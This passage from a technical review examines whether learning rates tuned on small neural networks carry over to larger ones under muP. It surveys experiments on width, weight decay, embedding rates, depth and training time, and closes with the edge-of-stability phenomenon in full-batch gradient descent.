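| SGD learning rate | η·n (SP: η) | η | η/n (SP: η) |
| Adam learning rate | η | η/n (SP: η) | η/n (SP: η) |

In practice, people replace the factor n in the corrections with n/n₀, where n₀ is a base width at which muP and SP coincide. With n₀ = 128 and a master rate of 0.001, an Adam-trained network of width 8,192 uses 0.001 for its input weights and 0.001/64 ≈ 0.000016 for the rest. When people say the best learning rate stays the same under muP, they mean the master rate, while most of the actual rates fall as the network widens.

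Transformers also need a change in attention, the part of the network that determines how much each token draws on the others. It scores each pair of tokens by multiplying two lists of d numbers, a query and a key, entry by entry and adding up the products. The usual recipe divides the sum by √d, which is right for unrelated random lists. But training makes queries and keys correlated, and the sum then grows in proportion to d. If each product averages 0.5 after some training, dividing by √d gives a score of 4 at d = 64 and 16 at d = 1,024. Dividing by d, as muP does, gives 0.5 in both cases.

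In an equivalent version of the rule, Dey and colleagues divide the network's output by n/n₀ and leave the output weights' initial size unchanged. This suits language models that use one table for both input and output tokens.

### One step of training in a two-layer network

*Tensor Programs V* illustrates SP's problem with the smallest possible network, a linear one that takes one number x and returns one number:

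f(x) = (V·U) x

U holds the n input weights and V the n output weights. Under SP, each entry of U has variance 1 and each entry of V has variance 1/n. One SGD step with a learning rate of 1 changes V to V + θU and U to U + θV, where θ depends on the input, the label and the loss but not on the width. The network then computes

f(x) = (V·U + θ U·U + θ V·V + θ² U·V) x

U·U is a sum of n squares that average 1, so it is about n. Under muP, V has variance 1/n², the learning rate for V is 1/n and the rate for U is n. The second term becomes θ U·U/n and the third becomes θn V·V, and both are about θ at any width. With θ = 0.1, the four terms have these typical sizes (± marks a term with a random sign):

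| Term | SP, width 256 | SP, width 8,192 | muP, width 256 | muP, width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output before the step | ±1 | ±1 | ±0.06 | ±0.01 |
| Effect of updating V | 26 | 819 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Effect of updating U | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Joint effect of both updates | ±0.01 | ±0.01 | ±0.0006 | ±0.0001 |

No single learning rate works for SP, because updating V has n times the effect of updating U. Lowering the rate to 1/n brings the effect of updating V back to 0.1, but it also divides the effect of updating U by n, to 0.0004 at width 256 and 0.00001 at width 8,192, so the input layer practically stops learning.

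The same thing happens in a transformer. *Tensor Programs V* tracked how a transformer's internal values changed over the first four Adam steps at different widths. Under SP, the output scores and attention scores changed more in wider networks, while the token embeddings changed by the same amount at every width. A learning rate small enough for the scores would leave the embeddings of a very wide model nearly untrained. This agrees with Kalra and Barkeshli's finding that correcting only the embedding layer's learning rate made SP match muP.

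### What muP predicts and what it leaves open

The argument that correctly sized updates keep the best learning rate fixed relies on the existence of a limit. To give the sum of n random numbers of typical size 1 a typical size of 2, we multiply it by c = 2/√n. This is 0.2 for 100 numbers and 0.02 for 10,000, so copying c from the small problem to the large one gives a total ten times too big. If we write c = α/√n, the answer is α = 2 for both. *Tensor Programs V* argues that the master rate η under muP is like α. As it widens, the trained network approaches a limit, so the loss as a function of η approaches a fixed curve, and the lowest point of that curve approaches a fixed value.

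This leads to two claims:

- The master learning rate that gives the lowest training loss approaches a positive constant as the width grows. The same holds for other settings of the optimizer and the initial weights, such as momentum and the shape of the learning-rate schedule.
- With all hyperparameters fixed, a wider network's training loss is never higher than a narrower one's, at any point in training, apart from noise between runs.

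The second claim has weaker theoretical support. The paper reports it as an observation for networks whose output weights start at zero. The claim may depend on the architecture. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* derives the muP rule for models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks, and finds that the rule doesn't reliably make larger models better.

The theory doesn't give the best learning rate, which still has to be found with a sweep at a small width. It also doesn't cover changes of dataset or task, or regularization settings such as weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training). The right amount of regularization depends on both the amount of data and the model's size, and muP accounts only for the model's size. Weight decay can even affect the stability of the learning rate, according to *Weight Decay may matter more than μP* (2025). For changes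 in depth, batch size, sequence length and training time, *Tensor Programs V* offers experiments but no derivation.

### Why the best rate settles before the loss does

If a network of width 256 were already close to its infinite-width limit, its best learning rate would carry over to wider networks, but its loss would also be close to the limit, so training a wider network would gain little. Copying hyperparameters is useful only if the best learning rate stops changing much at a small width while the loss keeps improving as width grows. *Tensor Programs V* reported that this happens and left the explanation to future work.

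*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* studies linear networks with L hidden weight matrices, trained by gradient descent on the whole dataset, with the input and output weights frozen. The network's output after any number of steps is a polynomial in the learning rate η. After one step under μP, every coefficient beyond the linear one vanishes as the width n grows, so the loss becomes a parabola in η and there is a formula for the best learning rate. For a single example whose input has an average squared entry of 1, the best rate in this limit is 1/L. The gap between the best rate at width n and its limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. In the paper's simulations, the gap shrank at that rate up to a width of 1,024 and then faster, for reasons Hayou couldn't explain.

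Under SP, the best one-step learning rate goes to zero as width grows. For later steps, the proof shows that the best rate under muP converges to a positive constant if the limiting loss has a single lowest point. Because the proof doesn't establish how quickly the rate converges, it doesn't explain why a small network is enough.

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out what "quickly" has to mean. They compare a network of width n with an infinitely wide one using three gaps:

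- aₙ, the difference between their best losses
- bₙ, the difference between their best hyperparameters
- cₙ, the loss an infinitely wide network gives up by using the narrow network's best hyperparameters

Suppose the loss curves of a network of width n and a much wider one differ by at most aₙ at every learning rate. Using the narrow network's best learning rate in the wide one then raises the wide network's loss above its minimum by cₙ, which is at most 2aₙ. If that minimum is quadratic with curvature H, a learning rate that is off by b adds ½Hb² to the loss, so the gap bₙ between the two best learning rates is at most 2√(aₙ/H). These bounds assume only that the loss curves converge as width grows, and in the worst case cₙ shrinks only as fast as aₙ. Ghosh and colleagues call transfer fast when cₙ shrinks faster than aₙ. They prove that, for large computing budgets, fast transfer is exactly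 the condition under which tuning a small model and copying the result beats spending the same budget on tuning the large model directly.

If aₙ falls as n^(−α) and bₙ as n^(−β), the condition is β > α/2. With α = 0.5, a network 16 times wider has a loss gap a quarter as large. The extra loss from copying the learning rate falls to 1/256 if β = 1, but only to a quarter if β = 0.25, which fails the condition.

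muP doesn't guarantee the fast case. Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer network under muP with Adam to tell whether a point in 64 dimensions lay inside or outside a ball. The best learning rate kept drifting as the width grew, and the measured exponents were close to the worst case. They suspect that the task is to blame, since a two-layer network needs an enormous number of units to represent a ball. In another artificial task the best rate jumped abruptly at a width of 8,192, so the value found up to that width was clearly wrong for larger networks. By contrast, they proved that the ridge penalty of a random-features model transfers fast, since its loss gap falls as 1/n and the cost of copying at least as fast as 1/n². So the explanation has to involve the data, the optimizer and the architecture as well as the scaling rule.

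The curvature of the loss may determine which learning rate works best. On a loss with constant curvature λ, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2/λ, and it is fastest at 1/λ. Networks with the same sharpness (largest curvature) should therefore tolerate similar learning rates even if their losses differ. Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found that under muP, the sharpness (in units that match the master rate) followed nearly the same curve at every width, while the losses grew apart. Relative to a network of width 4,096, the gap in loss widened over training roughly as time to a power above 0.6, but the gap in sharpness shrank towards zero. Under the scaling that leads to the lazy regime, sharpness fell as the width grew, and the best learning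 rate changed.

A two-layer linear network shows how this can come about. With one input and a target of w*, its training depends on only three numbers: its output w, and the average squared input and output weights, e and v. Writing r = w − w* for the error, one step of gradient descent gives

w → w − η(e + v)r + sη²wr²

e → e − 2sηwr + sη²vr²

v → v − 2sηwr + sη²er²

Width enters only through s, which is 1 under muP and 1/n under the lazy scaling. The sharpness at a solution is e + v. If training starts at w = 0 and e = v = 1, with a target of 1 and η = 0.3, two steps raise e + v from 2 to 2.5 under muP at any width. Under the lazy scaling, it rises by only 0.002 at width 256. Under muP, networks of different widths start from slightly different values, but those differences shrink as 1/√n.

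The evidence from real networks is only a correlation, as Noci and colleagues acknowledge, and measuring curvature took too much computation for them to test very large models. Under muP the sharpness often rises to about 2/η and stays there. Because that value depends on the chosen learning rate η, agreement between widths partly reflects the shared rate and is weak evidence about which rate is best. But when they made networks deeper under a suitable extension of muP, the sharpness curves agreed while staying below 2/η and the best rate still carried over, so reaching that threshold isn't essential. Under some scalings that allow feature learning, the sharpness curves drifted apart and the best rate moved too. Late in training with cross-entropy loss, even muP networks began to differ in sharpness, and their best rates shifted slightly.

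Hong and Wang (2025), in *On the Provable Separation of Scales in Maximal Update Parameterization*, prove that in sufficiently wide muP networks, large-scale quantities such as the shape of the loss landscape stabilize early in training, while individual weights change much more slowly. This would justify choosing hyperparameters from short runs as well as from small models. It is a less direct answer to the puzzle, which is about the loss and the best learning rate rather than individual weights.

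Ghosh and colleagues propose that the loss reduction has two parts. One hardly depends on width and determines the best learning rate, while the other improves with width but barely changes with the learning rate. To separate them, they smoothed the path of the weights over time so that the loss change at each step was close to the gradient times the weight change. For each weight matrix, they then split this product into contributions from separate directions and ranked them by size. In small transformers trained with Adam on Wikipedia text, the 60 largest contributions per matrix made up most of the loss reduction and were nearly the same at every width. The remainder improved with width, mainly late in training.

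If the width-dependent remainder of the loss is nearly flat in the learning rate, it moves the optimum very little. Suppose the stable part of the loss is a valley with curvature 0.2, with the learning rate measured in doublings, and the remainder changes the loss by 0.02 per doubling. The combined minimum shifts by 0.02/0.2 = 0.1 doublings, and ignoring the shift raises the loss by 0.02²/(2 × 0.2) = 0.001. The remainder can still lower the loss by any amount as the network widens. In the transformers, the part of the loss that width n can still remove fell as n^(−0.52), dropping to about a quarter between widths 128 and 2,048, while the best learning rate from width 128 remained essentially optimal.

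The proposal also fits the worse transfer seen with Muon, a newer optimizer that spreads each update more evenly over many directions. With Muon, only about the ten largest contributions were the same across widths, and in the largest networks the rate copied from width 128 was noticeably worse than the best one. Transfer was much better with a related optimizer that limits the number of directions. The pattern also held for individual examples in a two-layer network on CIFAR-10. The best rate was the same at every width for the 25% of test images learned almost entirely through the largest contributions, but it fell as the network widened for the 5% that relied most on the smaller ones. A small proxy model could therefore mislead a developer who cares mainly about hard cases.

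This evidence is qualitative. Ghosh and colleagues couldn't measure the exponents α and β in realistic networks, and they used width 2,048 to approximate infinite width. They also chose how many directions to count as stable by comparing the widths after training, so the split was fitted after the fact. On a second language-model task, Muon's split looked different at different learning rates. Nobody has derived from the data and the architecture why most of the loss reduction should come from a few directions that are the same at every width.

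## Does a learning rate tuned on a small model stay the best on a large one?

muP is meant to let researchers tune the learning rate on a small proxy model and reuse it on a much larger target model. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some trained the large model with the small model's settings and checked whether it beat one trained with an older recipe. Others swept the learning rate again on the large model to see whether the best value had changed. The second test is stricter, but it takes several large training runs.

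### The 2022 tests

*Tensor Programs V* first tested the small CIFAR-10 networks from the opening section, where the best rate stayed the same under muP but not under SP. Yang and colleagues then tuned a translation model with 40 million weights by searching for settings on a proxy with 4 million. The same amount of computation allowed 64 trial settings on the proxy but only 5 on the target. They repeated the search 25 times and scored the results by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The median was 35.33 through the proxy and 35.00 with direct tuning. When they copied the settings from the small model under SP, training diverged. Given equal numbers of trial settings, direct tuning did slightly better, though the difference vanished as the number grew. The proxy's advantage therefore came from using less computation per trial.

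Copying settings to BERT-large, a model with 350 million weights that learns to fill in hidden words, was harder because the proxy was smaller in both width and depth. The proxy had 13 million weights, and each trial on it took about 1/220 of the compute of a full BERT-large run, so trying 256 settings took roughly as much compute as training BERT-large once. The copied settings gave a test loss of 1.683, against 1.731 for a well-tuned published recipe.

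The largest test used a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that had 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. The proxy had a width of 256 and about 40 million weights, and tuning it took 7% as much compute as training the target. The table compares the resulting model with a re-run that used GPT-3's original settings and with OpenAI's published scores. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick a sensible continuation. Few-shot means the prompt includes several solved examples.

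| Measure | 6.7B, tuned by proxy | 6.7B, re-run | 6.7B, published | 13B, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.98 | 2.03 | – | – |
| LAMBADA, no examples (%) | 73.5 | 70.8 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| LAMBADA, few-shot (%) | 74.7 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 81.3 |
| HellaSwag, no examples (%) | 72.0 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot (%) | 72.4 | 66.4 | 67.3 | 71.3 |

The proxy-tuned model was about as good as the published model of twice its size, except on few-shot LAMBADA, where it scored below every other model in the table. Some of its improvement over the re-run baseline may come from two other differences between the runs. Yang and colleagues discovered after finishing that the baseline had mistakenly used absolute attention, which tracks each token's position in the text, while the proxy-tuned model used relative attention, which tracks distances between tokens. The proxy-tuned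 model also kept diverging in 16-bit arithmetic, so they trained it in 32-bit arithmetic, but they didn't have the resources to repeat the baseline that way.

Lingle objected that the GPT-3 experiment shows the copied settings worked well, but not that the best learning rate stayed the same, because nobody swept the rate at 6.7 billion weights.

Yang and colleagues (2022) also tested the claim that a wider muP network is never worse than a narrower one with the same settings. They trained four-layer GPT-3 models at widths from 256 to 32,768. The wider models matched or beat the narrower ones throughout training, except briefly around 100 million tokens. They attributed this exception to noise, since they ran only one seed.

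### Changes that moved the optimum

Lingle's sweep, the worked example from the opening section, was the stricter kind of test. In his baseline network, the best learning rate stayed at 2⁻⁶ from width 128 to 2,048. He then changed one feature of the network or its training at a time and repeated the whole sweep.

The best learning rate stayed the same in most cases. Lingle added bias terms, switched to a cosine learning-rate schedule, set the initial query weights to zero, normalized the embeddings, tried two newer nonlinearities in place of ReLU, and let the attention heads share keys and values. He also restored SP's initial output weights, and made the batch four times larger or smaller while scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. None of these changes moved the optimum on a grid of learning rates spaced a factor of four apart.

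Five changes did move it. The last column, calculated from his results, gives the extra loss at width 2,048 from using the rate that was best at width 128:

| Change | Best rate, width 128 | Width 512 | Width 2,048 | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trainable gain per unit | 2⁻⁴ | 2⁻⁴ | 2⁻⁸ | 0.052 |
| One trainable gain per layer | 2⁻⁴ | 2⁻⁴ | 2⁻⁶ | 0.017 |
| SP's attention scale | 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻⁶ | 0.030 |
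| Weight decay | 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻⁶ | 0.033 |
| Lion optimizer | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻⁸ | 0.008 |

(Gains are multipliers applied after a normalization layer, which rescales the signals to a standard size. Lion is an optimizer that moves every weight by the same amount at each step and uses only the sign of its update.)

These losses are small beside the improvement of about 0.44 from widening the network from 512 to 2,048. Still, the theory doesn't predict the failure with SP's attention scale. Lingle kept each attention head at size 128 at every width, so dividing the scores by √128 instead of 128 only changes them by a constant factor, which shouldn't affect transfer.

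He repeated the width-128 runs with three seeds to see which failures came from noise. Averaging moved Lion's best rate to 2⁻⁸, the same as at the larger widths. The gains and weight decay still failed. SP's attention scale failed in low-precision arithmetic, but the best rate moved to 2⁻⁶ when he stored the activations and gradients in 32 bits, so that failure came from rounding in a very narrow proxy. He didn't repeat the wider runs, so the noise in their best rates is unknown.

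Two of the remaining problems have simple remedies. Trainable gains made the largest models worse at the rate that was otherwise best, so developers lose little by leaving them out. For weight decay, Lingle suggested using it in the target but not in the proxy. In his experiment with models of up to 10 billion weights, this changed the proxy's best rate from 2⁻⁶ to 2⁻⁵, the value that was best for the two largest models. This is weak support, because the proxy's loss at 2⁻⁴ was only 0.002 higher than at 2⁻⁵, about the variation between seeds, and he chose the remedy after seeing the failure.

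### Why the original evidence looked so good

Some of the 2022 evidence for transfer came from transformers trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, and those experiments made the method look better than it was. In *u-μP*, Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024) reproduced that kind of setup, which used a constant learning rate and too many passes through the same text. The models overfitted, so the validation loss was useless, and transfer looked "misleadingly good".

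Blake and colleagues then switched to ordinary training for a model like Llama, Meta's family of open language models, and the best learning rate changed with width. It transferred across widths again after they removed the trainable gains, as Lingle had suggested, and used independent weight decay, which doesn't shrink when the learning rate does.

This largely explains why the early studies seemed to disagree. Lingle's baseline had neither gains nor weight decay, so its best learning rate stayed the same, while a standard Llama recipe includes both. Experimenters found both remedies by trial, not from the original derivation of muP. *Tensor Programs V* had already listed weight decay among the settings that don't transfer.

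Blake and colleagues' version of muP, u-μP, starts every weight, activation and gradient at a typical size of one, which keeps the numbers within the range of low-precision formats. They trained models of about 1, 3 and 7 billion weights mostly in 8-bit arithmetic with no significant loss of quality. At 7 billion weights, the models were competitive with SP models on standard tests, but their loss was higher than SP's for most of the run and caught up only late.

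In this large-scale work, a proxy with 8 layers and a width of 512 was too small, because its loss was too noisy to pick the best settings reliably. Doubling the width fixed this. The best settings also differed from those in the earlier small experiments, which used different text. This is expected, because the theory covers changes in model size but not in data.

### How much of the work does weight decay do?

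Kosson, Welborn and colleagues argue in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) that muP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language-model training, and that weight decay keeps the updates similar across widths after that.

Their argument concerns the relative change in a layer's output Y when the weights W change by ΔW:

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = R · ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖

The bars measure the overall size of a matrix. The alignment ratio R measures how much more strongly the layer's inputs line up with the weight update than with the weights. muP is derived by assuming that updates line up fully with the inputs at any width n, while random weights line up only in proportion to 1/√n. R therefore starts out proportional to √n, and muP compensates by making the relative weight change shrink as 1/√n.

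When Kosson and colleagues trained Llama networks of different widths, R quickly fell to about 1 in all of them. They show that this can happen when batches are large compared with the width, as they often are in practice. Once R no longer depends on width, the relative weight changes should be the same at every width, so muP's compensation becomes an error.

Weight decay can cancel that error. In AdamW, updates tend to enlarge the weights and decay shrinks them. Once the two balance, the relative weight change is proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. The default software multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, so when muP lowers η, it also weakens the decay, and relative changes stay smaller in wide networks. Independent decay multiplies the weights by 1 − λ instead, which is equivalent to raising λ in the default version by the same factor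 that muP lowers η. This keeps ηλ, and therefore the relative change, constant.

For a network made 16 times wider, with its hidden learning rate divided by 16, the values relative to the narrow network are:

| | Start of training | Later, default decay | Later, independent decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change in weights | ¼ | ¼ | 1 |
| Alignment ratio R | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative change in output | 1 | ¼ | 1 |

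muP is right in the first column. Later, the wide network with default decay learns too slowly at a given master rate, and only independent decay restores the match. In their tests, with up to a billion weights and 20 billion tokens, the best rate transferred well with independent decay and poorly with the default. Without any decay, the result was in between. They explain this by the growth of the weights. If nothing shrinks them, their size eventually becomes proportional to the learning rate, so the relative changes stop depending on that rate.

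On this account, muP works mainly as a hidden warmup. Warmup is the usual practice of starting with a small learning rate and raising it early in training. muP initially makes the relative weight changes smaller in wide networks, and independent decay gradually removes the difference. Kosson and colleagues report that a stronger explicit warmup can largely replace muP's scaling. They used a simplified version of muP that scales the layers' learning rates but drops the special treatment of attention and the output layer.

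Kalra and Barkeshli give weight decay a smaller role. In their experiments, the more stable variants of SP and muP transferred reliably without any decay, and adding decay didn't make an unstable variant transfer reliably. With a fixed number of training steps, stronger decay made the losses easier to predict but also raised the loss they extrapolated to infinite width. The two groups' measurements are compatible, because Kalra and Barkeshli always raised λ as η fell and so never tested the default decay that causes the drift in Kosson and colleagues' runs. The groups disagree about whether independent decay produces transfer or only avoids disrupting it, and Lingle's decay-free baseline favours the second view.

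### The embedding layer

Kalra and Barkeshli trained transformers of width 128 to 2,048 on educational web text for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each. They then fitted one formula to the losses at all widths n and log learning rates ν:

L(ν; n) = L∞ + A·n^(−α) + ½C·n^γ · (ν − ν∞ − B·n^(−β))²

The loss falls towards L∞ as n^(−α), the best rate settles as n^(−β), and the valley's curvature changes as n^γ. The cost of a copied rate, compared with the loss still to be gained by widening, then changes as n^κ, where

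κ = α − 2β + γ

If κ is negative, errors in the learning rate matter less as the model grows. When γ = 0, κ < 0 is the condition that Ghosh and colleagues gave for fast transfer.

For muP they measured κ = −2.64, well below zero. The exact value means little, because they capped the exponents at 2 and assumed fast convergence whenever the best learning rate hardly changed. The formula also has eight adjustable constants, so a good fit describes the results after the fact rather than predicting them.

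SP did better than its reputation suggests. Its κ was also strongly negative, and its loss at infinite width was only slightly worse than muP's. But this version of SP already divides every layer's learning rate by n, whereas the rule that diverged in the 2022 tests left the learning rate unchanged. SP was also unstable near the best learning rate, which made its losses noisy and the error of the fit about three times larger than muP's.

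The instability came from the embedding layer, whose learning rate shouldn't fall as width grows. Correcting that one rate in SP brought it level with muP on all three scores and made its curves as smooth as muP's, while lowering the embedding rate in muP brought the instability back. Lowering it partway through muP training left the final loss 0.1 to 0.2 higher, with a larger increase the earlier the change, and raising it early in SP training removed the instability. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 behaved the same way when only the input layer's rate was corrected.

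The effect of attention scaling was less clear. Adding muP's attention scale to SP made κ strongly positive, and so did removing it from muP. In both cases, errors from copying the small model's learning rate would do more harm as models grow. The components interact, so changing one at a time doesn't show what each contributes.

Blake and colleagues disagree that the embedding rate should stay constant. They found that the best embedding rate, relative to the other rates, fell with width n as 1/√n, so they divided it by 4 in a network 16 times wider. Under their rule, a model of width 2,048 reached the same loss as a model of width 4,096 under the constant rule. They offer no theoretical justification for it. Kalra and Barkeshli tested only a constant rate and one that falls as 1/n, so their result doesn't exclude a rule in between, such as 1/√n.

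### Depth, batch size and training time

Width is the only dimension that the original theory covers, but a real proxy is usually also shallower and trains for less time.

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so a deeper network adds more terms. A common correction multiplies each layer's contribution by m^(−a), where m is the ratio of the target's depth to the proxy's. If the contributions were random, their sum would grow as the square root of depth, and a = ½ would keep its size constant. If training makes them point the same way, the sum grows in proportion to depth, and a = 1 is needed. For a network four times deeper than the proxy, a = ½ halves each contribution and a = 1 quarters it. Blake and colleagues used a = ½ and found that the best learning rate drifted more with depth than with batch size or training time. They recommend that a proxy differ from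 its target mainly in width.

*Tensor Programs V* reported that the best settings generally carried over across depth, batch size, sequence length and training time once each exceeded a minimum, such as 4 layers or 5,000 steps. But the best spread of the initial weights didn't transfer well across depth, and transfer across depth worked only in transformers that normalize each layer's input rather than its output. Lingle found that the best learning rate was the same at widths 128 and 512 in a network four times deeper than his baseline, but he didn't test transfer from a shallow network to a deep one.

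Training time causes the most trouble at scale, because developers usually increase the data along with the model. Kalra and Barkeshli used the common rule of 20 tokens per weight, which makes the number of steps grow as n². muP's derivation assumes a fixed number of steps. In this setting, weight decay no longer raised the final loss, but it pushed κ from negative values to around zero, so transfer became less forgiving. Making ηλ fall as 1/n² reduced the shift in the best rate, but the shape of the loss curves still changed with width, and the right rule for decay is unknown.

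Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, estimated how the best rate depends on training time by fitting a formula to sweeps:

η* ∝ N^(−0.22) · D^(−0.35)

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the data lowers the best learning rate by about 22%, and doubling the model size lowers it by about 14%. Without a correction, the best rate for a proxy trained on 200 billion tokens would therefore be more than a third too high for a run on 500 billion. Blake and colleagues found that the best rate drifted only slightly with training time, but their runs were much shorter. The formula applies only to the training setup Zhou and colleagues used, in which the learning rate stays constant after warmup.

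### A head-to-head test against a fitted rule

Zhou and colleagues then compared their formula with muP on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. For the formula, they tried seven learning rates on models with 0.55, 1, 2 and 3 billion weights, training each on about 120 billion tokens, and extrapolated the losses to longer runs. For muP, they varied the learning rate and the size of the initial weights on a proxy model with 2 billion weights. They supplemented the 2022 rules with published extensions for mixture-of-experts models, depth and weight decay, and with a rule for training time from Mlodozeniec and colleagues.

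They trained two target models on 500 billion tokens. One had 4 billion weights, of which 0.53 billion were active for each token, and the other had 12 billion, of which 1.3 billion were active. The fitted rule gave better results at both sizes throughout training. After a final stage of 100 billion tokens with a falling learning rate, the 4-billion-weight models scored as follows on two multiple-choice exams:

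| | muP | Fitted rule |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English) | 42.23% | 43.51% |
| CMMLU (Chinese) | 40.58% | 42.81% |

This is the largest direct comparison between the two approaches, but it doesn't show why muP did worse. Zhou and colleagues didn't sweep the learning rate at the target sizes, so the copied rate may have been wrong. muP may also have trained these models worse even at its best rate, or one of the added rules may be at fault. The comparison didn't extrapolate the formula far, since its largest target was four times bigger than the biggest model in the fit.

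They also looked for the imbalance between layers that muP is supposed to correct. Using separate learning rates for the embedding, hidden, output and routing weights instead of a single rate lowered the loss by at most 0.01. The internal signals of their SP models didn't blow up with width. When they removed query-key normalization, which rescales the query and key vectors that attention compares, the attention scores blew up again. Newer architectures may therefore already fix one of the problems muP was designed to solve.

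The finding on separate rates is compatible with Kalra and Barkeshli's emphasis on the embedding layer. They found that SP reached nearly the same loss as muP once they had swept the learning rate. Correcting the embedding rate mostly made that loss more predictable from small models, and Zhou and colleagues' comparison of tuned rates at a given size doesn't measure that predictability.

The Muon optimizer has been tested less. Ghosh and colleagues found that learning rates copied from small models did worse with Muon than with Adam, and Kalra and Barkeshli leave Muon to future work.

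### Use by developers

Kosson and colleagues list several open language models whose developers used variants of muP, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, LLM360 and models from Cohere and the Falcon team. The evidence for the largest commercial models is indirect. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest muP. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report includes *Tensor Programs V*, which OpenAI staff helped write, in its references, but Blake and colleagues point out that the report's text never cites it.

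Adoption of muP shows that developers find it useful, but doesn't show that it finds the best learning rate. Lingle observed that the adopters he reviewed hadn't checked whether the best rate for a small model was still the best at around 10 billion weights. Cerebras-GPT used muP only for models of up to 2.7 billion weights, although its largest model had 13 billion. Other developers fit formulas instead, as DeepSeek did in 2024 for both learning rate and batch size.

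### Does theory or fitting predict better?

The answer depends on what grows. When only width changes and the other settings suit muP, muP uses one small sweep to predict the best rate to within about a factor of two for a model thousands of times larger. Extrapolating from a curve fitted to small models' best rates can fail badly. In Lingle's finer SP sweep, the best rates were 2⁻⁶ at width 128 and 2⁻⁷ at width 512. A power law through these two points predicts 2⁻⁸ at width 2,048, but the best rate there was 2⁻¹². Using the predicted rate would have given a loss of 2.902 instead of 2.574. Two points are very few for a fit, but someone hoping to avoid large sweeps would have this kind of data.

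When model size and data grow together, the theory has no derived rule for the change in training time, and the exponent of −0.35 comes from measurement. The fitted rule did better in the one direct comparison for this case, but fitting it required sweeps on models with up to 3 billion weights.

Developers who use muP rely on both its derivation and experiments. The 1/n rule for hidden layers comes from the derivation, while the advice to drop trainable gains, the switch to independent weight decay and Blake and colleagues' embedding rule came from experiments. The theory has since explained why independent weight decay helps, but it didn't predict this. So muP correctly predicted in advance how the best learning rate behaves across widths, but the recipe that makes it reliable in modern training was partly fitted to experimental results afterward.

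## Can theory predict the path that an optimizer takes?

muP supplies a rule for copying a learning rate to a wider network, but no account of what the weights do once training begins. The best predictions of that path cover full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole dataset, so chance plays no part once the initial weights are set. For training on small random batches, theory predicts much less, mainly how the learning rate should change with the batch size.

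### The stability limit

Take a loss with one weight x and constant curvature S, L(x) = ½Sx². Its slope is Sx, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηS) xₜ

The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, which requires S to be below 2/η. At η = 0.02, the limit is 100. With a curvature of 90, each step multiplies the weight by −0.8, so it jumps back and forth across the minimum but gets closer each time. With a curvature of 110, each step multiplies it by −1.2, and after 50 steps it is about 9,000 times as far from the minimum as at the start.

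The curvature of a network's loss depends on the direction. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent evolves independently along each eigenvector of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), so training with learning rate η diverges if the curvature along any one of them exceeds 2/η. Textbooks therefore concluded that the learning rate should stay below 2 divided by the largest curvature, called the sharpness.

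### Networks climb to the limit

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness of networks during full-batch training. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, which they called "progressive sharpening". The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the loss spiked, as the quadratic calculation predicts. But training didn't diverge. The sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η, while the loss fluctuated over short periods and fell over long ones. They called this state the "edge of stability".

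They found this in eleven small architectures trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text, and in three standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, the sharpness rose again until the network was back at the edge of stability.

Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, was a harder test because it changes the limit. Cohen and colleagues proved that the limit is (2 + 2β)/η for one common form of momentum and (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)) for another, where β is the share carried over. At η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the limits are 380 and 136, compared with 200 without momentum. In their tests at η = 0.01, the sharpness levelled off at the value given by the matching formula, and a coincidence near 2/η wouldn't explain that agreement.

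Keeping the sharpness below the limit is possible but makes training very slow. When a VGG network (a convolutional image classifier) was trained with nearly infinitesimal steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. To stay below the limit throughout, the learning rate would have to be less than 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the limit is only 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps.

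There are exceptions. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training. Sharpening is also weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. The effect of width agrees with the kernel theory, in which the curvature of an infinitely wide lazy network stays constant.

Theory supplied the 2/η threshold for sharpness but predicted that training would diverge above it. Cohen and colleagues credit Jastrzębski and colleagues with conjecturing in 2020 that sharpness keeps rising for as long as training is stable, though Jastrzębski's group ran no full-batch experiments. The explanation of why training remains viable at the threshold came later.

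### Why training doesn't diverge

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the answer in the third-order term of the loss, which the quadratic calculation drops. Suppose the weights oscillate around a point w̄ along the sharpest direction u, and are currently a distance x from it. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xS·u + ½x² ∇S

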